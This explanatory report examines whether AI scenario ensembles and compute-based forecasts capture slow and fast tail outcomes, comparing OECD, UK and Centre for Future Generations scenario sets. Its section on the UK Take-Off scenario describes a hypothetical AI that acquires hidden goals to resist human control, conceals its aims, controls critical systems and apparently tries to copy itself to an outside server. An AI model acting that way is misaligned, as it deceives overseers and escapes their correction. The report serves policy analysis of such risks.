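# Can scenario ensembles capture the tail outcomes of AI progress?

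## What are scenario ensembles, and what counts as a tail outcome?

A scenario ensemble is a set of possible futures that researchers or planners build to compare. Climate scientists have used such sets for decades to study how much the world might warm and how different policies would affect that warming. Governments and research groups now build them for artificial intelligence (AI), where progress might stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up sharply. Parsons (2013), in *Formalizing Scenario Analysis*, traces the term to Gibbs, who formalised the idea of a collection of alternative systems in 1902. Parsons adds that there is still no formal theory of how many scenarios a set should have.

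Some ensembles are a handful of written scenarios. The authors pick the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine them in different ways, and describe how the world might look by a given year under each combination. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, ranging from a slowdown to a take-off, with no likelihoods attached. Officials use such scenarios to test plans by checking which futures a policy would fail in. Five scenarios are few enough for a department to work through, and prose can cover things that are hard to measure, such as public trust.

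Other ensembles are hundreds or thousands of runs of a computer model. A modeller writes equations that link inputs to an outcome and then varies the inputs, often by Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the modeller chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input, then repeatedly draws a random value from each distribution and runs the model on those values. After ten thousand runs, the modeller can report, for example, that 5% of the results were above some level. The results also show how uncertainty about the inputs affects uncertainty about the outcome, and which input contributes most.

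The percentages an ensemble produces describe its simulations. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) uses the example of a forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow happens only once, so the figure often means that it rains in 70% of a weather service's simulations. How that share relates to the actual weather is a separate question.

Ensembles of both sorts often include a baseline scenario, which assumes no new policy response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, similarly defines a baseline in its glossary as a scenario with no climate policies beyond those already in force, legislated or planned (IPCC, 2014). Modellers run the model with and without a new policy and treat the difference as the policy's effect. A baseline can therefore look alarming just because it assumes nobody reacts, and it is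 a poor guide to what will happen if people do.

### How compute, algorithms and data drive capability

Most quantitative ensembles for AI start from three inputs. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the connections whenever it makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

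The examples are the data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run the system. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Bigger networks and more data require more compute. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Forecasters multiply physical compute by the gain from better methods to get effective compute. If a new method halves the compute that a task requires, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute for that task.

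*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows where the multiplication comes from. It infers a capability score for each model from standard tests and relates that score, C, to the training compute, F. The relation has the form

C = k ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed score shrinks each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The same equation can take the form C = k ln(F × A), with A equal to exp(b/k). F × A is the effective compute. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to the score, so inputs that grow exponentially produce a score that climbs in a straight line.

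That equation has no separate term for data, which reflects a judgement about what limits progress. According to *AI in 2030* (2025), a study of current trends by the research group Epoch AI, training datasets for language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the largest training runs could use up all public human-written text before 2030. Epoch AI still treats compute as the tighter limit. Developers can use compute to generate new data, for example by having a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check and then training on the results. How well this will work is uncertain. If synthetic data disappointed, capability could lag behind growth in compute, and a model with only two inputs would not capture the change.

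Compute now also matters after the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after that run and from letting them work longer on each question. An ensemble that counts only the main run's compute leaves out part of what drives these gains.

### Nine steady paths

A small example shows what an ensemble built on these inputs can and cannot contain. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 3, 4 or 5 a year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2, 3 or 6. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, so 3 is a moderate slowdown. The algorithmic rates of 2 and 3 are close to published estimates: *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds about 2.1 and cites an earlier estimate of 2.8. The rate of 6 is the central figure from *A Rosetta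 Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Combining the rates gives nine paths, and the table shows effective compute on each after four years as a multiple of its starting level.

| | Algorithms 2× a year | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3× a year | 1,296 | 6,561 | 104,976 |
| Compute 4× a year | 4,096 | 20,736 | 331,776 |
| Compute 5× a year | 10,000 | 50,625 | 810,000 |

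On the lowest path, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6 each year, or 6⁴ = 1,296 over four years. On the highest path, it grows by a factor of 5 × 6 = 30 each year, or 30⁴ = 810,000 over four years. The highest result is 625 times the lowest, which seems like a very cautious range.

Yet all nine paths describe much the same future at different speeds. Each grows at a constant rate, so none accelerates or stalls. The lowest path also reaches 810,000, about three and a half years after the highest. The gap is even smaller on the logarithmic capability score, where the highest path gains only 1.9 times as much as the lowest over the four years.

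The width of an ensemble is the distance between its lowest and highest results. Its coverage is how many of the different possible courses of events it includes. An accelerating path shows the difference. Suppose effective compute multiplies by 4 in the first year, 8 in the second, 16 in the third and 32 in the fourth. After four years it has multiplied by 16,384, which is below the middle cell of the table. An observer who checked only whether the four-year result fell inside the range would notice nothing unusual. But the path starts slightly below the slowest of the nine, with total growth of 4 times compared with 6 after one year, and 32 times compared with 36 after two. If the yearly multiplier kept doubling, the path would be inside the range from the end of the third year to the end of the sixth, and above the top by the end of the seventh.

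A stall can go unnoticed in the same way. If progress on the fastest path stopped after three years, the path would finish the fourth year at 27,000, well within the range. If it stopped after two years, the path would finish at 900, below the slowest path in the table.

Widening the inputs does not produce an accelerating path. The full set of estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* runs from no algorithmic progress to a fiftyfold gain each year. Using those limits in place of 2 and 6 stretches the nine-path range to between 81 and about 3.9 billion, but every path is still steady. Running the model more often does not help either. Ten thousand Monte Carlo runs that drew compute growth from between 3 and 5, and algorithmic growth from between 2 and 6, would fill in the range from 1,296 to 810,000, but none would accelerate if each run kept its two rates fixed.

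The example varies the numbers in a model but keeps the equation the same. Uncertainty about those numbers is called parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations or causes belong in the model, such as whether better AI speeds up AI research. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* borrows a similar division from Funtowicz and Ravetz, who distinguish uncertainty in a model's input data, uncertainty in the modelling, and uncertainty about completeness, which covers everything left out because nobody knew to include it. They regard this last kind as impossible to quantify or remove.

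Climate ensembles can be partial. The IPCC's *Representing Uncertainty in Climate Scenarios* points out that a set of runs from global climate models may capture some of the uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given forcing, yet miss the uncertainty about future land use or about how emissions change the composition of the atmosphere. Researchers can widen the coverage by combining models with different equations, but only as far as the models really differ. Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, studies a large collection of scenarios from many modelling teams and still finds what he calls "missing variety", meaning that the collection doesn't adequately represent the relevant uncertainty.

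Structure also affects how likely the ends of a range are. The nine paths treat compute and algorithms as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that is right, slow growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. In the extreme case, the two always move together, so that 3 always goes with 2, 4 with 3, and 5 with 6. Only three of the nine paths then remain, and the range is unchanged. But if the remaining paths are equally likely, the chance of the highest result rises from one in nine to one in three. A modeller who wrongly assumed independence would therefore think the extremes much less likely than they are.

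### The slow tail and the fast tail

A tail outcome is a low-probability outcome at the far end of a distribution, often with large consequences. Whether an outcome is in the tail depends on whose distribution is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of top AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A large survey of AI researchers cited in the review gave a median date of 2047 for a similar but stricter milestone. The same outcome can therefore be central in one forecast and in the tail of another. A set of written scenarios without likelihoods has no distribution, so a scenario in it can be extreme only by comparison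 with the others.

The fast-end outcome that receives most attention is a fast take-off, in which AI research ability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. The usual proposed cause is AI that does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Definitions vary and can classify the same events differently. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls a take-off "fast" if it takes minutes to days and "moderate" if it takes months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a take-off slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Rapid progress inside a laboratory that released no products could be fast by Bostrom's definition without affecting the economic output that Christiano measures.

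The slow tail includes a long plateau and a collapse of investment. AI has been through "winters" before, when research advances dwindled, and Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of another: a technical plateau, compute shortages, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They don't develop that scenario, and largely assume that present trends persist. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of current language models, has said that human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade" and that the distribution has a long tail, so it could take much longer. Slow outcomes have costs too. On current trends, Epoch AI expects the computing clusters behind leading models in 2030 to need investments of around $200 billion each, and a stall would leave companies with hardware and power contracts for demand that never arrived.

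The question of whether scenario ensembles can capture the tails of AI progress has two parts. The first is whether an ensemble contains the tail at all. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) observes that it is often difficult to design an exhaustive set of scenarios, and comparing an ensemble with other people's scenarios cannot establish that it is exhaustive. For example, the 40 emission scenarios in the IPCC's special report together span most of the range in the earlier literature, but we don't know from this how much of the possible future that literature covered.

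The other part is whether the ensemble gives enough information about the tail to plan for it. Planners do not always need a probability. Sarma and colleagues, for example, think a crisis over Taiwan demands full preparation even if officials judge it unlikely. A probability alone can also be of little use, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a given policy would change that chance. Similarly, readers of a take-off scenario that described only the end state would learn that such a future is conceivable, but not how much warning to expect or which decisions had to come early.

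## What range do published AI scenario sets cover, and what do they leave out?

Published scenarios for AI in 2030 run from a halt in progress to systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. Three sets show how their builders arrived at that range and what they left out. They come from the OECD (an organisation of mostly high-income countries), the UK's Government Office for Science, and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank in Brussels).

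### How far the ranges reach

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible futures into four classes: progress stalls soon after 2025, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities. The paper draws on evidence available up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts.

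They describe each class by scoring AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a five-point scale where 5 is roughly human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. If progress stalls, the scores are the same in 2030. If it slows, four rise by one level, and if it continues, all nine rise by at least one. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two physical ones.

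Each class also has two variants. In most of them, a few abilities advance faster or slower than the rest. "Forgetful AI", for example, is a version of continued progress in which memory and learning stay weak. The variants of the accelerating class instead reach higher ability levels. Artificial general intelligence scores 5 on every ability, and superintelligence exceeds the human level on all but the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues call both speculative, and they give superintelligence a single paragraph with no dates or task lengths. The lowest outcome in the range is a stall, which leaves AI about where it was, but they state no upper limit. They also don't claim that the set is exhaustive. For instance, none of the four classes covers rapid progress until 2027 that then flattens.

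The UK set, from the Government Office for Science, starts at a higher level of capability. Its five scenarios follow three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and in both slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028. A department that used only this set would not test a policy against AI that stopped improving in 2026.

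The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* organises its scenarios along two axes. The first is the pace of progress. At the fast end, AI that automates research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous agents, while at the gradual end, progress levels off and developers settle for narrower tools. The second is centralisation, meaning whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. The work also draws on other factors to arrive at five core scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two possible endings, making ten in total.

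Plateau is on the gradual side of the set, but one of its branches ends in a security crisis. In early 2027, a fictional leading company stakes its future on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse and investors leave, though cheap and useful tools keep spreading. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders strip out its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

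The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same range for 2030, with progress slowing or plateauing, continuing at current rates, or accelerating dramatically. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because contributors to these reports consulted one another and could share a blind spot. Hobbs and colleagues thank the Safety Report's writing team for its input. Hobbs also advised on the UK set, and he and Docherty contributed to the Centre's. The OECD and UK texts describe the robots in their fastest scenarios in the same words.

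### Turning four classes into curves

Hobbs and colleagues add numbers because words such as "slows" and "accelerates" don't show the size of a change. They use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length was doubling about every seven months for software tasks. Annex D of the OECD paper starts from that trend and adjusts it differently for each class.

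| Class | Rule | OECD figure for software tasks in mid-2030, at 50% success | Worked example, starting from 26 minutes at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The horizon doubles once and stops | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 11 hours |
| Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 111 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month | About 17,200 hours |

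The worked example applies the rules to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which completed 26-minute software tasks 80% of the time. It covers the 56 months from October 2025 to June 2030 and assumes that the first doubling of task length takes seven months. Under the accelerating rule, task length reaches more than eight years of work for one person, at 2,000 working hours a year.

That result depends heavily on the 10%. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction s, the time T in months that n doublings take is

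T = 7 × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

With s at 0.1, about 15 doublings fit into 56 months, compared with 8 on the steady path. However many doublings occur, T can never exceed 7/s, which is 70 months, so the curve reaches infinity in August 2031, just over a year after the scenario ends. With s at 0.05, the 2030 horizon would be about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks. With s at 0.125, the curve would reach infinity in June 2030. Hobbs and colleagues describe their extrapolations as indicative. That caution is essential for the accelerating class, because a small change in the assumed value of s can move the 2030 horizon from eleven working weeks to infinity.

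Their published figures do not show this sensitivity, because they give every long horizon as "over 1 month". The accelerating class has that entry in six of its seven domains. For mathematics and for using a computer, the continuing class has it too, so on those measures the two classes are indistinguishable. (The stall figure aged quickly for a different reason: by February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, METR's estimate for leading systems was already about 12 hours.)

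The Centre for Future Generations tracks the automation of AI research in its scenarios with RE-Bench, a METR test of seven machine learning tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The Centre expects the test to stop being informative at about 1.7, and only its Take-off scenario exceeds that score. The starting growth rate for training compute ranges from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times in Take-off, and it declines over time in each scenario. Even the Take-off rate is below Epoch AI's estimate that compute has been growing four to five times a year. The set therefore leaves out a future in which compute keeps growing as it has, and the speed of its fast scenarios comes from automated research.

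### Inside the UK's Take-Off scenario

Take-Off is the only UK scenario with the top capability score. In it, leading AI systems from 2029 outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, learn continuously and pursue goals over any length of time. The main cause is automated AI research, which sets off rapid rounds of self-improvement. Larger training runs, more efficient algorithms and better supporting software also contribute. Scientific breakthroughs that would otherwise take decades happen within years.

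The Government Office for Science combines this speed with the worst safety score on its scale. In its scenario, the leading system acquired hidden goals during training, to resist human control and gain influence, that its developers did not notice. The system now controls critical systems and hides its aims well enough that each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to check. People raise concerns, but decision-makers dismiss them because they fear losing a race with China.

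The leading US companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which keeps the best systems to itself for several months before giving close allies limited access. China has nationalised its AI industry and is catching up. Unemployment rises above recession levels while economic growth returns to the pace of the post-war boom.

This scenario is hard to classify under the definitions of take-off that Sarma and colleagues recount. Post-war growth rates are far below the roughly 19% a year needed to double output in four years, so the economy does not reach even the first threshold in Christiano's definition. Bostrom's definition does not classify the scenario either, because the scenario gives no date for human-level AI.

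### What one fast scenario leaves open

The take-off could start earlier or later than 2029. If it came in 2027, a law or a power station due in 2028 would arrive too late, while a take-off in 2032 would fall outside the set. Short notes on how each UK scenario might develop towards 2040 do mention later breakthroughs. After Slow Burn, for example, a sudden advance might catch institutions off guard. But these notes are too brief for a department to test a plan against them in any detail.

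The speed of self-improvement is also unspecified. "Rapid" could mean that AI research runs three times faster or three hundred times faster. The Centre for Future Generations treats AI research as automated once AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold, so both cases fall into the same category.

In the UK scenario Take-Off, one partnership dominates and a rival is close behind. If ten developers were at a similar level instead, a government could not slow progress through an agreement with one of them, but a hidden flaw in one company's system might do less damage. The Centre's scenarios vary more than the UK ones in how concentrated development is. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models for anyone to download, the Centre gave its own Take-off scenario an ending in which advanced development is spread across more countries and companies.

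Take-Off also says little about how much warning officials would get. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the scenario doesn't date the leak or indicate how long anyone had to respond. The Centre's stories do include intervals, because they are written year by year. In "Decentralised mayhem", four months separate the first company's breakthrough from its rival's model, and outsiders break the safeguards by December 2027. The Centre invented those dates, but a planner can still check whether an emergency procedure would fit between them.

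With only one fast scenario, it is also hard to separate the effects of speed from those of everything else in the scenario. If a policy fails under Take-Off, the cause might be the speed of progress, the hidden goals, the rivalry with China or mass unemployment. A second scenario with equally capable but safer AI would help to separate these causes. The first UK edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), included such a pair. The table compares its two most capable scenarios with Take-Off, using the 2026 names for the factors.

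| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (first edition) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (first edition) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Take-Off (2026) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A capability score of 5 now stands for more capable AI than it did in the first edition, because AI has improved since. Even so, at the fast end, the 2026 set no longer includes futures where very capable AI is fairly safe or futures where anyone can download it.

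### How extreme combinations drop out

These gaps come from how scenario writers narrow down their options. For the first UK edition, in 2023, officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

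The vote removed eight combinations that had already passed the coherence test. The officials also deliberately left out any largely favourable future because they wanted every scenario to contain problems for policy to solve.

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the general method but separated job losses from adoption, bringing the number of factors to six. It moved constraints such as shortages of compute and data into the capability factor and rewrote the evidence and the stories. It also added a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly supports workers, to better balance risks and opportunities. Six factors with two extremes each would produce 64 combinations, twice as many as before, but the set still has five scenarios.

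The Centre for Future Generations began with far more. It turned nine factors into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI research is automated and whether a binding international safety agreement exists, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then published four kinds of combination that it had ruled out:

- Alignment is unsolved, meaning that no method reliably gives AI its developers' goals, but AI research is not automated. The authors judged misalignment less critical in such a world.
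- One developer leads all others by at least a year, the US lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement. The authors considered this impossible.
- Powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. The authors accepted that this was plausible, but thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted fewer scenarios.
- The US and China are in an all-out AI race, but AI research is not automated. The authors called this unrealistic.

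Applied literally, these four rules still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The authors then reduced these to about ten by grouping similar futures and choosing the groups they thought mattered most to decision-makers. That step cut the set by a much larger factor than the explicit rules did, and it is harder for an outsider to check.

The Centre's longer list of candidate factors included one from the fast tail, a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre left it out of the nine because it judged that such a take-off mostly raises the chance of misalignment. But a government with less than a month to respond would need quite different plans from one with two years, even if the risk of misalignment were the same.

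### Do the reasons hold up?

The simplest reason to keep a scenario set small is that people have to use it. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for no more than about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming its readers. That limit is sensible for a workshop, but specialists could still have a longer list. The UK officials could publish all 13 shortlisted combinations in an appendix, with a sentence on each, and readers who wanted only five could skip it.

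The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted a small scenario set. It assumed high AI capability, picked Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each one to create more extreme conditions. This gave it a better test of fast progress, but its version covers less of the slow tail than the original because it dropped both slow scenarios.

Coherence is a good reason to exclude a combination of outcomes that contradict each other by definition. An American developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone while the US lead over China is under a year. But a Chinese developer could be a year ahead of everyone, which would put the US lead under a year. Read literally, the Centre's rule excludes this future too.

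The rule about an AI race is weaker because it depends on a guess about how governments behave. The Centre assumes governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. But they might start racing because they expect such gains. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet the world splits into US-led and Chinese-led blocs and state cyberattacks raise tensions. This falls short of the all-out race the Centre has in mind, but it suggests other experts would have set the rule differently.

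The UK scenarios are baselines that exclude any action by the UK government. This works as a test method, though the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Other governments can still act, and in Take-Off the US and Chinese governments both intervene heavily. Of the other two sets, the one by Hobbs and colleagues lists policy among the possible causes of a stall or an acceleration, and the Centre's makes an international agreement one of its nine questions. The fast scenarios in the three sets therefore differ in how much government action they include.

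None of the three sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great to assign them, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. Likelihoods are outside the scope of the UK set. The Centre considered adding them but wanted readers to focus on the decisions that could lead to each future.

The authors judge likelihood when they build the sets, because rejecting a combination as implausible means giving it a very low probability. Hobbs and colleagues also provide a rough ranking by reporting that the levels their experts expected for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing classes. It is reasonable not to print a precise probability that nobody can defend, but without a cut-off, planners cannot tell whether the authors rejected a future because they gave it a one in ten chance or one in ten thousand. Only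 the second would be a good reason for a government to ignore a catastrophe.

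## How do forecasts from compute, algorithms and data arrive at their ranges?

Forecasts based on compute trends usually attach percentages to their results, unlike the written scenario sets. Those percentages depend on which inputs the forecasters vary, how far they vary them, and how they combine conflicting evidence. These choices are easy to see in a 2025 forecast of how many AI models will exceed certain amounts of training compute, because its arithmetic is simple.

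### From total compute to a count of models

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks, so the number of models above it affects the regulator's workload. The forecasters estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Both are 90% intervals, which leave out the lowest and highest 5% of the simulated results.

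The forecasters start with the total compute available for AI and divide it between training and other uses, such as answering users' questions. They assign part of the training compute to the largest run and the rest to smaller ones, then count the runs above each threshold.

Putting a larger share of training compute into the largest run can reduce the number of models above a compute threshold. As an invented example, suppose developers have 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, use 40% of it for training, and put a tenth of that into the largest run. That run uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the remaining 3.6 × 10²⁸ is enough for 360 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. If the largest run took half of the training compute instead, it would be five times bigger, but the remainder would be enough for only 200 such runs.

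Growth in total compute compounds every year. The forecasters had two rates to choose from, a historical one of 6.3 times a year and a slower projection of 3.4. They gave the slower rate three times as much weight, which produces a median of

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate is 4.4 standard deviations above the median, so with normally distributed noise, fewer than one draw in 100,000 would reach it. They therefore gave almost no probability to that rate continuing, even though they had given it a quarter of the weight.

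This happens because the forecasters averaged the two rates before adding the noise. If they had instead centred three quarters of the runs on 3.4 and a quarter on 6.3, average growth would be the same, but about one run in eight would have growth of 6.3 or more. After four years, total compute would have multiplied by about 1,575 at the historical rate and 283 at the median rate.

Switching to equal weights would raise the median to 4.85 and roughly double total compute after four years. The interval would move up without becoming much wider, and the historical rate would still be 2.9 standard deviations away.

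The width of the range also depends on how often the modeller draws a growth rate. If the modeller draws one rate per run and keeps it for four years, the 90% interval for total compute spans a factor of about five. If the modeller draws a new rate each year, high and low years partly cancel out, and the interval spans a factor of about 2.2. One draw per run suits uncertainty about the long-term trend, while yearly draws suit temporary disruptions such as a late delivery of chips.

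There is good reason to expect slower growth than in the past. The same forecast has the world's stock of AI chips growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, and compute use cannot grow almost three times as fast as the hardware for long. That justifies a low probability for the historical rate, but one in 100,000 is far lower than the evidence supports.

### What Epoch AI's shaded bands include

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) addresses much the same question with three scenarios. For each year, Epoch estimates the compute of the largest training run by multiplying investment in the largest computing cluster by the performance that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then draws the sizes of other models from the historical pattern and adjusts for how many models it expects near the frontier.

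The forecast covers "notable" models, such as those that set a new state of the art or attract many citations. Only one model in the group's data, xAI's Grok-3, had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. The table shows the three inputs that differ between scenarios and the resulting counts.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
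| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

On the charts, the shaded 80% interval around each scenario's line includes uncertainty about hardware performance per dollar, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models, but not about the three inputs in the table. The interval around the median line therefore shows how the count might vary if investment and the number of models followed the median path exactly, and is not an 80% interval for the actual count.

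When the researchers varied one input at a time, two of the uncertainties included in the bands, hardware performance and training time, had little effect on the counts. The distribution of compute mattered more, and using the pattern from one unusual year instead of another could change a count by up to a factor of two.

The highest and lowest scenarios for 2027 differ by a factor of eight. The 90% interval of 45 to 148 models spans only a factor of 3.3, even though it is for a date about two years later. The forecasts count slightly different groups of models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's researchers set out to show plausible extremes, while the other forecasters drew growth rates from a narrow distribution around one median.

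Even so, the researchers limited how extreme the scenarios could be. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off. No scenario includes a fall in investment, because the researchers considered the 15-year trend and companies' building plans strong evidence against a downturn.

The researchers' aggressive scenario first assumed a $2 trillion cluster in 2030. They halved that after checking how much electricity all the training runs together would need, and cut the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion for the same reason. The aggressive scenario still requires around 700 gigawatts (GW) for training, although the researchers expected about 100 GW for all AI worldwide. They call this plausible but unlikely.

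Each outer scenario also sets all three inputs to an extreme at once. As in the nine-path example, the chance of this combination depends on how closely the inputs move together. The researchers don't estimate that relationship, so readers can't convert the distance between the outer lines into a probability.

The researchers also tested the method on past data. Using trends up to 2022, they predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four thresholds. Using trends up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. But in these tests they extrapolated total training compute directly, so the results are not evidence that the investment scenarios are wide enough.

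### Why extend the trend at all?

In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI argues that forecasters should assume recent growth will continue unless they find a clear reason it won't. Training compute has grown at a fairly constant rate since 2010. Someone who extended the trend in 2020 could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, did not disrupt the trend. If growth continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025.

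An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, compared a constant growth rate with three alternatives: a sudden increase in the growth rate, a one-off jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. None of the alternatives fitted the data clearly better.

This is good evidence for using a constant rate over a few years. It is weaker evidence against a fast take-off, because AI was not doing most AI research during the period the data covers. *AI in 2030* treats rapid automation of that research as hard to rule out and as a major way that progress could exceed its projections.

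The main limits it considers could slow growth:

- Power: the largest training run would need about 10 GW by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Developers could spread a run over several sites or build solar farms, batteries and gas generators, but growth might stop at a few gigawatts.
- Investment: companies have to keep believing that larger models will pay for themselves. AI developers' revenues were growing about threefold a year, which would bring them to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A recession, regulation or disappointing models could end that growth.
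- Chips: most past growth came from using more chips at once. Longer runs offer little further growth, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model.

Epoch AI concludes that none of these limits clearly stops growth before 2030, but they can act together. For example, if investors lose confidence, power companies may also delay new plants, which would keep compute growth low even after confidence returned.

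### How data enters the forecasts

Epoch AI's model counts have no separate input for data. The researchers assume data is unlikely to limit growth before 2030, so uncertainty about data does not widen the range.

The assumption depends on several sources of data. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, which are words or parts of words. When datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, that tenfold range shifts the date when the text runs out by about 2.3 years. Epoch AI therefore thinks the text could run out before 2027, but might last until nearer 2030. Images, audio and video might make the stock ten times larger, though models have gained less from them so far.

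Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. In early 2024, OpenAI's systems were generating around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. That is between 4% and 36% of the stock of human-generated text. The amount of synthetic text is therefore less of a problem than whether models can learn anything new from it.

When a program can check a model's answers, for example by running tests on its code, developers can train the model with reinforcement learning. This makes the model more likely to repeat approaches that succeed. In training DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of generated tokens.

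This method needs less data but more compute, because making and checking each attempt both use computing power. It works best in mathematics and programming. In other subjects, developers may have to use another AI model as the judge, which is less reliable. Epoch AI also cites early evidence that the method may make a model use its existing abilities more consistently without giving it new ones.

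If synthetic data worked less well than expected, investors might also cut spending on compute. A forecast that included this connection would have more runs in the slow tail than one that varied investment alone.

### What happens if compute slows down?

A count of large models does not show what those models can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the quality of algorithms A:

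Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Economists often assume that research becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. Under that assumption, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a constant multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs.

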